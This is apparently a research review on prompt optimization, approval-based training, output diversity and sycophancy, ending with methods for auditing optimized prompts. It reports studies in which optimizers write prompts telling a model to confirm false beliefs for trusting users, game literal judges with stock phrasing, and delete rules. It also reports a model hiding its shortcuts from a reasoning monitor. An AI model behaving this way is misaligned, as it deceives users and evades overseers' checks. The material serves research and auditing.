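where p̂ᵢ is the probability the model stated, sᵢ measures how often those names have already appeared, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives one set 0.6 and another 0.4, and their values of s are 0.20 and 0.01. With λ = 10, the first set's chance falls from 60% to 18%. Proposing names in this way reduced repetition by 89% even without the running count, and the count brought the reduction to 95%. Verbalized Sampling and the placeholders therefore did most of the work.

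### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues' experiments help explain why asking a model for several answers works better than asking it to be random. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. They tried eight prompts that asked for one random choice per call, including step-by-step instructions for choosing, and the average error never fell below 0.43. When the model instead listed a set of examples or stated the probabilities, the error was 0.03.

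That contrast overstates the model's ability, because the prompts had already given the probabilities and the model only had to reproduce them. A test on 100 opinion questions is more informative. The usual method is to give the model a description of a person, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this for many people. In 57% of the cases examined, the model gave the same answer for the same person in all 50 repetitions, and the combined results had an error of 0.46 compared with a real survey. Asking the model once for the whole population's answers reduced the error to 0.22.

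For uses that need a separate answer for every simulated person, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the person's description, which gave 36 versions of the prompt. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those in the survey, so the added variety wasn't just noise.

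An optimizer that returns a single prompt eliminates any variety that different wordings would have produced. A developer could instead keep several high-scoring prompts and alternate between them, although none of these experiments tested that.

### How much a prompt can restore

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which seems to conflict with the results for prompts. But the only inference-time change they tested was suppressing Think's written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points, depending on the task, and the variety of the final answers hardly changed. Stories became slightly more varied, by 0.046 on a measure that post-training had lowered by 0.34. The experiment rules out the reasoning format as the main cause of the narrowing, but it didn't test asking for several answers or rewording the prompt.

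Changing how a model reasons can make its answers more varied even where removing the reasoning doesn't. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had a model reason in different languages and combined its answers, which gave more variety than they could otherwise reach.

A different prompt can restore some of the variety lost in post-training, because post-training makes many answers unlikely after an ordinary request without erasing them. But the evidence that prompts can restore all of it is weak. Verbalized Sampling left a third of the base model's variety missing on the poetry task, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no clear increase in the number of ideas. Running Verbalized Sampling on the Olmo 3 models, with the measures that Karouzos and colleagues used, would give a much better estimate of what only training can restore.

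### Training for variety

Jang and colleagues propose scoring groups of answers, where ordinary rewards score one answer at a time. The two stories from the earlier example scored 0.91 and 0.90, so a model that writes the first one twice gets a total of 1.82, and a model that writes both gets 1.81. A bonus of 0.05 for writing two different stories would put the second model ahead. A prompt optimizer could use the same kind of score.

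Developers have tried several ways of building variety into training. Diverse Preference Optimization chooses its training pairs by rarity as well as quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with explicit mode tokens, markers that condition the model's answers so that one request can get several distinct kinds of reply. *PRISM* (2026) gives the model a controllable way to produce different correct solutions, which preserved variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. A reward for variety can be hacked like any other score. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a finding that common measures of diversity favor short texts, so a model trained on one of them might learn to write shorter answers.

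Jo's method avoids a separate reward for variety by training the model to match the proportions in which people give different answers. One survey question asked how much priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. Of the respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done. Training on the most popular answer alone would push its probability towards 100%. Jo instead minimized

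−Σ P(v) log Q(v)

where P(v) is the share of people who chose answer v and Q(v) is the model's probability for it. This is lowest when the two match, so the model loses by becoming too certain and also by spreading its answers too evenly.

Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 70% of about 1,500 survey questions. On the questions it hadn't seen, its average distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Training worked nearly as well as choosing the best temperature for each question, without requiring the answers in advance.

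Open-ended answers were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people name, for example, something people read besides books. An answer can take several tokens, so Jo arranged the possible answers as a tree and trained the model to match the human proportions at each branch. On new questions, the average error fell by only 0.07, to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%.

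The model trained on *Family Feud* also became somewhat worse at creative writing, although it stayed coherent on unrelated tasks. Training it to match the spread of people's short answers to one kind of question evidently didn't make its output varied in general.

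## What optimizing for approval does to honesty, usefulness and voice

A score based on approval goes up when an answer pleases a user or an automated judge, whether or not the answer is true. Training can raise this score by changing the model's weights, which nobody can read directly. A prompt optimizer has to raise it through written instructions, which sometimes plainly describe how to mislead the user.

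### Reward hacking in plain English

Biddulph and Carroll studied this with the optimizer GEPA in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They built three settings, each with a deliberate flaw in the scorer:

- Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The scorer rewards the model for following the hint when there is one, and for answering correctly when there isn't.
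- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about incorrect or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others are skeptical. The scorer rewards the model for agreeing with the trusting users.
- In Word Chain, the model links words through familiar phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticizes its own work. An automated judge reads the criticism and may reject a link because of it, so the model scores higher if it insists that the chain has no faults.

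One of GEPA's prompts for Targeted Sycophancy instructs the model to use the notes to decide what kind of user it is dealing with. The model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or a cognitive error if the user consults doctors or lawyers, or cross-checks facts, but confirm the suspicion if the user relies on "blind trust". In the prompt's examples, the model tells a skeptical user that there is no scientific evidence that tiles are tracking them, but tells a trusting user that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and gives them advice about signal-blocking pouches.

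The prompt also specifies a voice. The model should greet users by name, profess deep empathy, sound serious and professional, write short paragraphs without headers, and bold the first few words of most paragraphs. Both groups get the same voice, so a trusting user couldn't tell from the tone that the content was false.

Much of this voice apparently didn't improve the score. Biddulph and Carroll use an automatic method to shorten a prompt by removing the parts that don't contribute to the reward. The shortened version kept the rule for sorting users and the kind of evidence to cite to each group, but lost the rules about greetings, bold text and tone. An optimizer can therefore give an assistant a strong voice that the score doesn't require. The original prompt attributes the style to an "Expert", so GEPA may have copied it from sample answers. In some runs the researchers showed GEPA answers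 from a teacher, a model they had trained on the same task with reinforcement learning.

They also compared GEPA's prompts with reinforcement learning at similar rates of hacking, checking whether the prompts described the hacking strategy and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, that reasoning only sometimes acknowledged that the model didn't believe the user's idea, and it very rarely mentioned the different treatment of trusting users.

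The comparison somewhat favors prompts, because the researchers chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it. Hacking that takes planning, as in coding tasks, usually shows up in the reasoning. In two of the three settings, every optimized prompt also earned less reward than reinforcement learning did, though showing GEPA the teacher's answers closed part of the gap.

### Deleting the bad instructions

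If a strategy is written out in a prompt, a developer can delete it, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitization. They had a language model remove only the instructions that described reward hacking. In general, the proxy score then fell, the model hacked less often, and the reward for what the researchers actually wanted rose.

The sanitized version of the shortened sycophancy prompt takes only a few lines to instruct the model to say "There is no scientific evidence...", cite psychology or stress, and make professional-sounding recommendations. Such replies are reasonable in this setting, where every user's idea is incorrect or speculative. But a user with a well-founded suspicion would get the same reply, so a sanitized prompt can still be poor.

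Sanitization also missed some instructions that looked harmless. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the hint was a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answers. A leftover line describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction that only concerned vocabulary, to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Sanitization still reduced hacking in these cases but didn't eliminate it.

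A prompt may also contain no trace of hacking that the model already did before optimization. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism from the start, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to leave it out. The researchers had to strengthen the request for criticism before the setting could work as a test. Wahi makes the related point that anyone can read an optimized prompt, but the same instruction may interact differently with different inputs.

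### Writing in the judge's vocabulary

Prompt optimizers also find flaws that nobody planted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automated prompt optimization in a company's contract analysis, legal compliance and code-quality work. In the compliance tasks, a model had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the offending words and explain the problem. An automated judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's.

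The judge was too literal. In one case, the model and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement, but gave different reasons. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

The optimizer then rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. In this production case, mentioned earlier, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. Some of the explanations that failed at first may have been good, in which case the higher pass rate was partly a correction. But people reading the reviews would now see the same stock language with every explanation, whatever was wrong with the clause. Wahi didn't measure variety, most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run.

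Another judge in the same project, which rated code quality, shows how misleading a small tuning set can be. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code, and developers adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores exactly matched the engineers' on 12 of them (80%). With the same instructions, the judge matched 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%), which implies 16 matches among the other 39 (41%). However, the labels for those 39 came from a model calibrated on the engineers' scores, so labelling errors may account for part of the drop.

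Two other incidents made the system less useful, or would have. In the first, a data-processing error had marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model correctly reported the omission, the judge counted this as a false alarm, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In the second, an early prototype that tuned the code-quality judge, the optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The program that collected the scores could no longer read the judge's output and silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the placeholder, which a person caught in an audit.

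*PrefPO* suggests that this kind of behavior is common in optimized prompts. Its researchers optimized 148 prompts from an instruction-following benchmark and had GPT-4.1 check for what they call prompt hacking, which is gaming the criteria without really satisfying them. GPT-4.1 flagged 85.8% of the prompts from the optimizer TextGrad and 37.2% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so some of the flags are probably false alarms. TextGrad's prompts did slightly better on the benchmark, with a success rate of 84.5% against 82.4%.

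Training can exploit the same sort of weakness in a judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that seemed to improve at SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while being trained for something else. Only 6.7% of the answers that GPT-4o, the judge, marked correct contained the reference answer. Some of the others may have been correct but worded differently, though probably not many. The model had learned a style, with headers, bullets, bold text and sections labelled "Key context:", that led GPT-4o to accept wrong answers. After the researchers switched to a simpler judge for training, none of their later models did this.

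### Variety before and after prompt optimization

Few studies directly measure how prompt optimization affects variety. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) provide the clearest before-and-after comparison in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*. They used GEPA to improve how Qwen3-8B plays tic-tac-toe. The optimized prompt made the model a stronger but much more repetitive player. In 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6.

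Against a perfect opponent, the optimized model played only two different games in 200. It played 100 times as X and 100 times as O, so it may have repeated one game for each side.

Good players choose from fewer moves because they avoid bad ones. But the optimized model still played much worse than a program that looks only one move ahead, so it had not converged on perfect play.

Sha and colleagues have a formula for how much variety a given level of skill allows, although they applied it to supervised fine-tuning and not to GEPA. In a position with n legal moves, k of them optimal, a player who picks an optimal move with probability p can have an entropy (a measure of unpredictability, in bits) of at most

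h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. With six legal moves, three of them optimal, the limit is 2.05 bits for a player who is right 90% of the time and 1.58 bits for a perfect one. Perfect play therefore costs about half a bit. A player who always makes the same optimal move has an entropy of zero, and the other 1.58 bits are an unnecessary loss. Much of the loss from fine-tuning was unnecessary in this sense, and training on all the optimal moves instead of one per position preserved more of the variety.

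Tic-tac-toe has no tone or wording, so this result concerns variety of behavior and not voice. It also comes from a single optimization run.

Prompt optimization can increase variety if the score rewards it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, built an optimizer called SEPO that returns ten system prompts instead of one. Each time the model answers, a program picks one of the ten at random. SEPO chooses them one at a time, and each new prompt I has to maximize

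min D(I, J), over the default prompt and every prompt J chosen so far

where D estimates how differently the model behaves under two prompts. The prompt's answers must also reach a minimum quality. Suppose one candidate differs from the three existing prompts by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another differs by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. SEPO picks the second, because its nearest neighbor is further away. The measure compares the opening tokens of the model's answers, not the wording of the prompts, since two very different prompts can produce much the same answers.

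Chen and colleagues tested three open models on four sets of creative tasks, with an automated judge scoring everything from 1 to 5. Diversity rose from 1.92 with ordinary sampling to 3.43 with SEPO, and novelty, meaning distance from the model's usual answers, rose from 1.00 to 3.34. Quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Much of the gain came from having several prompts. Ten prompts that a language model wrote without optimization reached 2.95 for diversity and 3.05 for novelty, and quality fell less, to 3.50.

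The researchers also adapted GEPA to optimize ten prompts together for variety, with a penalty for low quality. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests show how strongly the outcome depends on the weight of that penalty:

| Method | Penalty weight | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0 | 2.69 | 4.69 | 4.18 |
| GEPA | 0.05 | 3.50 | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| GEPA | 0.2 | 3.86 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
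| GEPA | 1 | 3.81 | 1.53 | 1.69 |
| SEPO | – | 3.62 | 3.54 | 3.52 |

With the heaviest penalty, diversity was about the same as the 1.47 this model scored with ordinary sampling in another of the paper's tests. A developer who cares mostly about a judge's quality score can therefore get almost no variety from the same optimizer, even with variety in the objective. SEPO produced more variety at similar quality, probably because it only requires a minimum quality and doesn't keep trading variety for more. No people rated the answers in this study.

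An assistant can become more varied without gaining a distinct voice. If it switches at random between ten system prompts, it could sound like a different writer in every reply, which may suit brainstorming but would be odd in a long conversation. The ten prompts that SEPO found for Qwen3-1.7B also transferred well to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where they raised diversity by 2.62 points and lowered quality by 0.45. If many developers installed the same ten prompts, each assistant would become more varied, but the assistants might become harder to tell apart.

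*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) used an optimizer to make artificial training data more varied. By its measure, repeated phrases became 10% to 19% less frequent on every task. But the data didn't always become more useful for training a classifier, because the optimizer's score rewarded only distance between examples.

The form of a prompt may matter as well as its content. *The Price of Format* (2025) compared bare task descriptions with prompts that used a chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the assistant's reply. Bare descriptions gave the most varied answers, and even a minimal dialogue format reduced variety considerably. The paper didn't test optimized prompts. Many of these are highly structured, with headings, procedures and output rules, but whether this structure also reduces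 variety is an open question.

None of these studies measured voice in the full sense or tested whether readers can tell separately optimized assistants apart. The claim that prompt optimization makes assistants sound alike is therefore an inference from how the optimizers and scorers work. There is direct but narrow evidence that prompt optimization can make a single model more repetitive.

### Training on approval

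The best-known case of a model becoming too agreeable involved training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

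The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It first tried to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, which was much faster than fully withdrawing the update. A prompt can therefore partly counteract a manner produced by training, and an optimized prompt can also bring one out.

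A controlled experiment suggests that a friendly manner can reduce accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to write more warmly in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those would have missed the problem.

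Models that the researchers trained to be colder did not lose accuracy in this way, so fine-tuning in general is an unlikely cause. When the researchers asked for warmth through a system prompt instead, the effects were smaller and less consistent. That result matters for prompt optimization because an optimizer could add such an instruction if warmth raised a judge's scores. However, the experiment trained models on warm examples rather than optimizing a score, so it shows that warmth can reduce accuracy but not how often optimization produces warmth.

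In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win the approval of simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Other language models played the audiences, so real customers and voters might respond differently.

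Penalties for bad behavior can also teach a model to hide it. In October 2026, Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally penalized a model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model would have seemed more honest to anyone who judged it by its reasoning.

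*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) deliberately produced a similar pattern in six toy settings with a very small model. In one of them, a correct answer earned 1 point, and on some requests each "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" earned another 0.1. Across the six settings, penalizing or discarding the examples of reward hacking that a monitor detected nearly eliminated the detectable kind but left high rates of the undetectable kind. The paper's method steers the unwanted learning into a separate set of weights, which the researchers then remove, and it reduced hacking more than the alternatives did.

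### Where optimized instructions help

Some optimized prompts are better prompts. In the largest of Wahi's production suites, with 100 cases, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases it used and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Memorizing the cases it used would not explain the gain on the held-out ones. *SecureForge* (2026) optimized prompts to reduce security weaknesses in model-written code, and GEPA's prompts reduced them significantly more than MIPRO's did. Most users would gladly give up some variety for safer code.

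An optimized prompt can also save time. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy on mathematics and cut its average response time by 30%, from 65.9 seconds to 45.8.

Optimization can also make a model less useful, even when the scorer only checks for correct answers. In a comparison in *MAGE* (2026), the seed prompt scored 62.4% on test questions, while GEPA's optimized prompts scored 34.0%. The paper attributes this drop to overfitting, which means the prompts fit the tuning examples too closely. A fixed prompt for mathematical reasoning, with no optimization, scored 70.0%.

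A uniform manner can be useful. Wahi's team rewrote the code-quality judge's rubric over several rounds, with no improvement. They then had the judge give its reasons before its score, changing nothing else, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A person who checks hundreds of contract reviews will probably also work faster if each one gives the verdict, the quoted clause and the reason in the same places. The stock preamble in Wahi's case was just as uniform, but it contained no information about the clause.

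### Which harms need a flawed score

Wahi's framework paper offers a way to separate the scorer's flaw from the effect of optimization. The gap for a model and its prompt, π, is

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

which is how far the proxy score overestimates the intended quality. With π₀ as the starting point, g(π₀) is the overestimate that existed already, and g(π) − g(π₀) is what optimization added. In the earlier example of the judge that liked padding, the gap was 1.0 at first (7.5 against 6.5) and 1.8 afterwards (7.9 against 6.1), so optimization added 0.8. The calculation makes sense only when both scores use the same scale.

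Biddulph and Carroll designed their scorers to reward deception, so their results show that an optimizer will write deceptive instructions when doing so raises the score, but not that ordinary scorers reward deception. The same limit applies to the toy settings with intensifiers. Wahi's literal judge, the GPT-4o judge that overrated answers with headers, and OpenAI's thumbs-up reward are better evidence about practice, because their developers wanted good answers and introduced the flaws by accident. But people tend to write up the failures they notice, so these cases can't show how often such failures happen.

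Other harms don't depend on an error in the scorer. Better play was a sensible goal for the tic-tac-toe model, and it did play better, but it lost nearly all its variety. The warm models had no scorer, only examples of a manner that many people like. The sellers in *Moloch's Bargain* are a less obvious case, because a count of sales leaves out the customers' interests. But if a company wants sales, the count measures what the company wants quite accurately, and a more accurate count would still leave those interests out.

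## How to detect that an optimized prompt has cost a model its voice or honesty

A developer who tracked only how well the tic-tac-toe model played would have seen just an improvement. Researchers found its loss of variety only when they counted how many different games it played. An auditor checking an assistant's prompt likewise has to measure what the optimizer's score leaves out, using the same requests before and after the change.

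### Why a rising average hides the loss

For a single request, the average score is

Ĵ = Σ π(y) R̂(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. Each answer adds to the sum separately. Suppose a model can write three metaphors, and a judge gives each of them 8 points. The average is 8 if the model uses all three equally often, and it is also 8 if the model always writes the first. The chance that two answers match, however, is one third in the first case and 1 in the second. The average score can't distinguish the two cases, because variety is a property of a set of answers. If the first metaphor scored 8.1, the average would even rise as the other two disappeared.

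Sycophancy also takes at least two answers to detect. "Yes, take the job" may be good advice, but the model is being sycophantic if it tells another user in the same position, who would rather stay, to turn the job down.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for a failure during which every measurement in use still looks normal. The blindness is incidental if the available data could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the measurement, and structural if no calculation on those data could reveal it. The paper's example of lost variety comes from reinforcement learning, but the argument applies to any score that grades one answer at a time. Blindness to a loss of variety is usually incidental, since the developer already has the answers and only needs to compare them. Blindness to whether readers miss the old voice is closer to structural, so the developer has to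 ask them.

Bajaj also cites a case from Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weeks while the number of output categories fell from 20 to 3. Pandey simulated these outputs and held accuracy steady by design, although Bajaj calls the data empirical. The case illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

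Pandey's simulation also shows that a measure of variety can fail to detect a collapse in variety. Its entropy score was 0.965 in a week with 20 categories and 0.973 in a week with only 8. The formula divides entropy by the maximum possible for the categories present, so the score measures how evenly the outputs are spread across those categories, not how many categories there are.

### Sampling answers under both prompts

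The audit needs requests that the optimizer has never used. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) deliberately gave a prompt optimizer the test examples as feedback. Accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. The audit's requests may also need to cover new topics. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that writes reports with citations, and kept every topic in their 500 test tasks out of the optimization.

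The auditor keeps the model version and sampling settings the same and collects, for example, 20 answers to each of 100 requests under each prompt, old and new, for a total of 4,000 answers. Most of the requests should be ones for which variety is useful, with factual questions kept in a separate group.

Most of the steps below come from published studies, though some of those studies compared models rather than prompts. Two steps, starting the optimizer from different personas and retraining a source classifier after a prompt change, are proposals. No published study appears to have run all of these tests on one optimized prompt. Lumer and colleagues come closest, but they measured citations and correctness, not voice.

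### Comparing wording, meaning and claims

The auditor can use EAD to measure wording, embeddings to measure meaning, and entailment scores to measure claims. One measure isn't enough. Chen and colleagues ranked methods using word counts, embeddings and an automated judge. Each measure gave consistent rankings across different halves of their prompts, but the three agreed with each other only moderately, so they must be measuring somewhat different things.

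The old prompt's answers are the main control because they respond to the same requests. To interpret the level of similarity as well as the change, the auditor also needs the reference that Schaeffer and colleagues introduced, which is pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. An average similarity of 0.75 is not especially high if those pairs average 0.71.

Human answers to the same requests would show whether the assistant's range is narrower than people's. They are hard to get because paid participants may submit a model's text as their own, though supervised writing sessions would avoid this. Without human answers, an audit can still show whether the new prompt made the assistant's answers more alike.

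A permutation test can check whether a model's answers changed more after a prompt change than chance would explain. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes one that samples answers before and after the change and calculates their similarities. Shuffling the "before" and "after" labels many times shows how often a difference that large arises by chance. The test detects only changes that affect the similarity scores, so it can miss a large change in tone if the embedding model barely captures tone.

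An audit for homogenization should compare how spread out the answers are, because comparing their averages can reveal a shift but miss a loss of variety. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method that compares averages to find out whether a service uses a particular known system prompt. It compares the average embedding of the service's answers with that of answers written under the known prompt. Suppose half of the answers under an old prompt have the embedding (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), while all the answers under the optimized prompt have (1, 0). Both averages are (1, 0), so the comparison would show no difference even though all the variety has gone.

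All these measures require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended search, which runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same ordinary text and lists the tokens whose raw scores most often rose after fine-tuning. In models with deliberately planted biases, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases. An auditor could try this on one model with two system prompts and look for newly favored phrases, but Kocher and colleagues tested only changes to the weights.

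### A worked example with 100 requests

For each request, the auditor calculates the average similarity among the new answers and subtracts the average among the old ones. Suppose the mean of these 100 differences is 0.04 and their standard deviation is 0.10. The standard error is

0.10 / √100 = 0.01

and the 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.01, or about 0.02 to 0.06. This is the paired formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives for comparing two models on the same questions. Pairing helps because some requests, like the one for a metaphor about time, produce similar answers under any prompt, and the subtraction removes that effect.

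Counting pairs of answers instead of requests would be a mistake. Twenty answers to a request form 190 pairs, so 100 requests give 19,000 pairs under each prompt. Using 19,000 in the formula would shrink the standard error to 0.0007. But each answer belongs to 19 pairs, and all 190 pairs come from one request, so the pairs aren't independent. More answers per request make each difference more precise, but they don't show what would happen on other requests, which the developer wants to know.

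Published evaluations have made this mistake. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, analyzed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as if they were independent. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ and there are m of them per prompt, the variance is too small by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With about 25 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.171 between them, the variance is inflated by a factor of 5.15. The 8,830 responses were therefore equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, as the paper acknowledges. The main findings held after the correction.

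The effect can be much smaller. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared research proposals by different models, grouping the 1,200 pairs by their 200 shared contexts widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. Requests can also be related to each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors when several questions concern the same passage, and the same applies if 100 requests cover only 20 topics.

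*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against simple intervals like the one above for samples of fewer than a few hundred data points. An auditor can check the interval with a bootstrap, which involves drawing 100 requests at random with replacement, recalculating the mean difference, repeating this thousands of times, and taking the middle 95% of the results. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies the effects of small prompt edits, resamples whole cases this way so that each original prompt stays with its edited versions. Resampling doesn't make up for having too few requests, and an auditor needs more of them to measure rare events such as an occasional reversed opinion.

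The average can also hide where the change happened. A mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would fit a small rise on most requests, but also a rise of 0.29 on 14 requests and no change on the other 86. The second pattern means the prompt has nearly eliminated variety on a particular kind of request, so the auditor should look at the individual differences and read the answers behind the largest ones.

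### Testing whether the voice is still recognizable

The source classifiers described earlier can test how distinct the assistant's answers are from those of other models. The auditor collects answers from the assistant and several competing products, trains a classifier on the answers to some of the requests, and tests it on the rest. After the prompt change, the auditor repeats this with the assistant's new answers.

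The second test needs a new classifier. The old one may fail after any change in the assistant's voice, even one that doesn't make it sound generic. If a new classifier recognizes the assistant as easily as the old one did at first, the voice has changed but is still distinctive. If the new one also does worse, its mistakes show which competitor the assistant now resembles.

The auditor should also repeat the test with the formatting removed, in case the classifier relies on trivial cues such as headers. Even then, the classifier may use differences that no reader would notice, so the auditor can also show people two answers from the assistant and one from a competitor, all to different requests, and ask which one doesn't belong.

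None of this identifies what caused the change. To test whether the optimizer pushes every assistant towards the same voice, a developer could run it several times on each of, say, five seed prompts that have the same task instructions but ask for a blunt, chatty, formal, dry or gentle manner. If the five assistants' answers are much more alike after optimization than before, the optimizer has erased differences that the developer put there.

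The repeated runs show how much the result varies by chance. Scoring the answers in two ways, with an automated judge and with a plain answer check, would help explain any convergence. If the personas converge only under the judge, the likely cause is the judge's bias toward certain styles. If they converge under both, the cause may be the proposer's usual writing style or the task itself.

*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) reports the nearest published experiment, which started two optimizers from three different instructions and compared only the resulting scores. COPRO did better with more detailed starting instructions, while SIMBA did best with concise ones. SIMBA would also complicate the persona test, because it adds rules to the starting instructions without rewriting them. A persona's wording would therefore survive regardless of its effect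 on the score.

A persona can also stay in the prompt but lose its effect. In *SPLICE* (2026), an optimizer rewrote the rest of a prompt while leaving one clause unchanged, and the score rewarded the model for breaking that clause. The model's compliance with the clause fell from 96.5% to 66.8% of the test examples where it applied. Developers therefore have to compare the model's answers before and after optimization, because the prompt may still say "be blunt" when the assistant is no longer blunt.

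### Reversing the user's opinion

A direct test of sycophancy is to ask the same question twice and change only the opinion that the user expresses. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a remark such as "I think maybe it's A" or "I think it's not A" to questions about moral conflicts, contested topics and the quality of two answers. No correct answer or automated judge is necessary, because the remark contains no new information and the model replies with a single word. For yes-or-no questions, their score is

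S = log₁₀ [(P(yes, nudged towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes, nudged towards no) + τ)]

where τ is 0.000001 and prevents division by zero. If the model says yes 60% of the time when nudged towards yes and 30% when nudged towards no, S is about 0.30. A model that ignores the remark scores 0. On the moral conflicts, the averages for six models ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3.

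The logarithm makes extreme scores hard to interpret. Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition of the test on answer quality. With 500 questions, that is possible only if the model chose the first answer about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. Choosing it even once when nudged away would have lowered the score to about 2.7. An audit should also report the difference between the two percentages, which one such exception would barely change.

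For everyday advice, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) first finds the side that a model consistently takes when the question is neutral, then asks again with the user preferring the opposite side. For factual questions, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only those that the model answers correctly both before and after the answer options are swapped, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for sycophancy. A before-and-after audit should use only questions that meet that standard under both the original and optimized prompts, so that the two sycophancy rates cover the same questions.

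Some answers will change with any edit to the prompt, so *Compared to What?* pairs each edit of interest with a baseline edit. If stating an opinion reverses 12% of the answers and adding an irrelevant sentence reverses 9%, the opinion itself accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

The wording of the test also affects the result. Bhalla and Gligorić found more sycophancy when the user sounded certain, and commands had the most consistent effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for fixing the form of the challenge, including how many times the user objects and whether they name an answer. An auditor should use several forms of challenge and test both prompts with the same ones.

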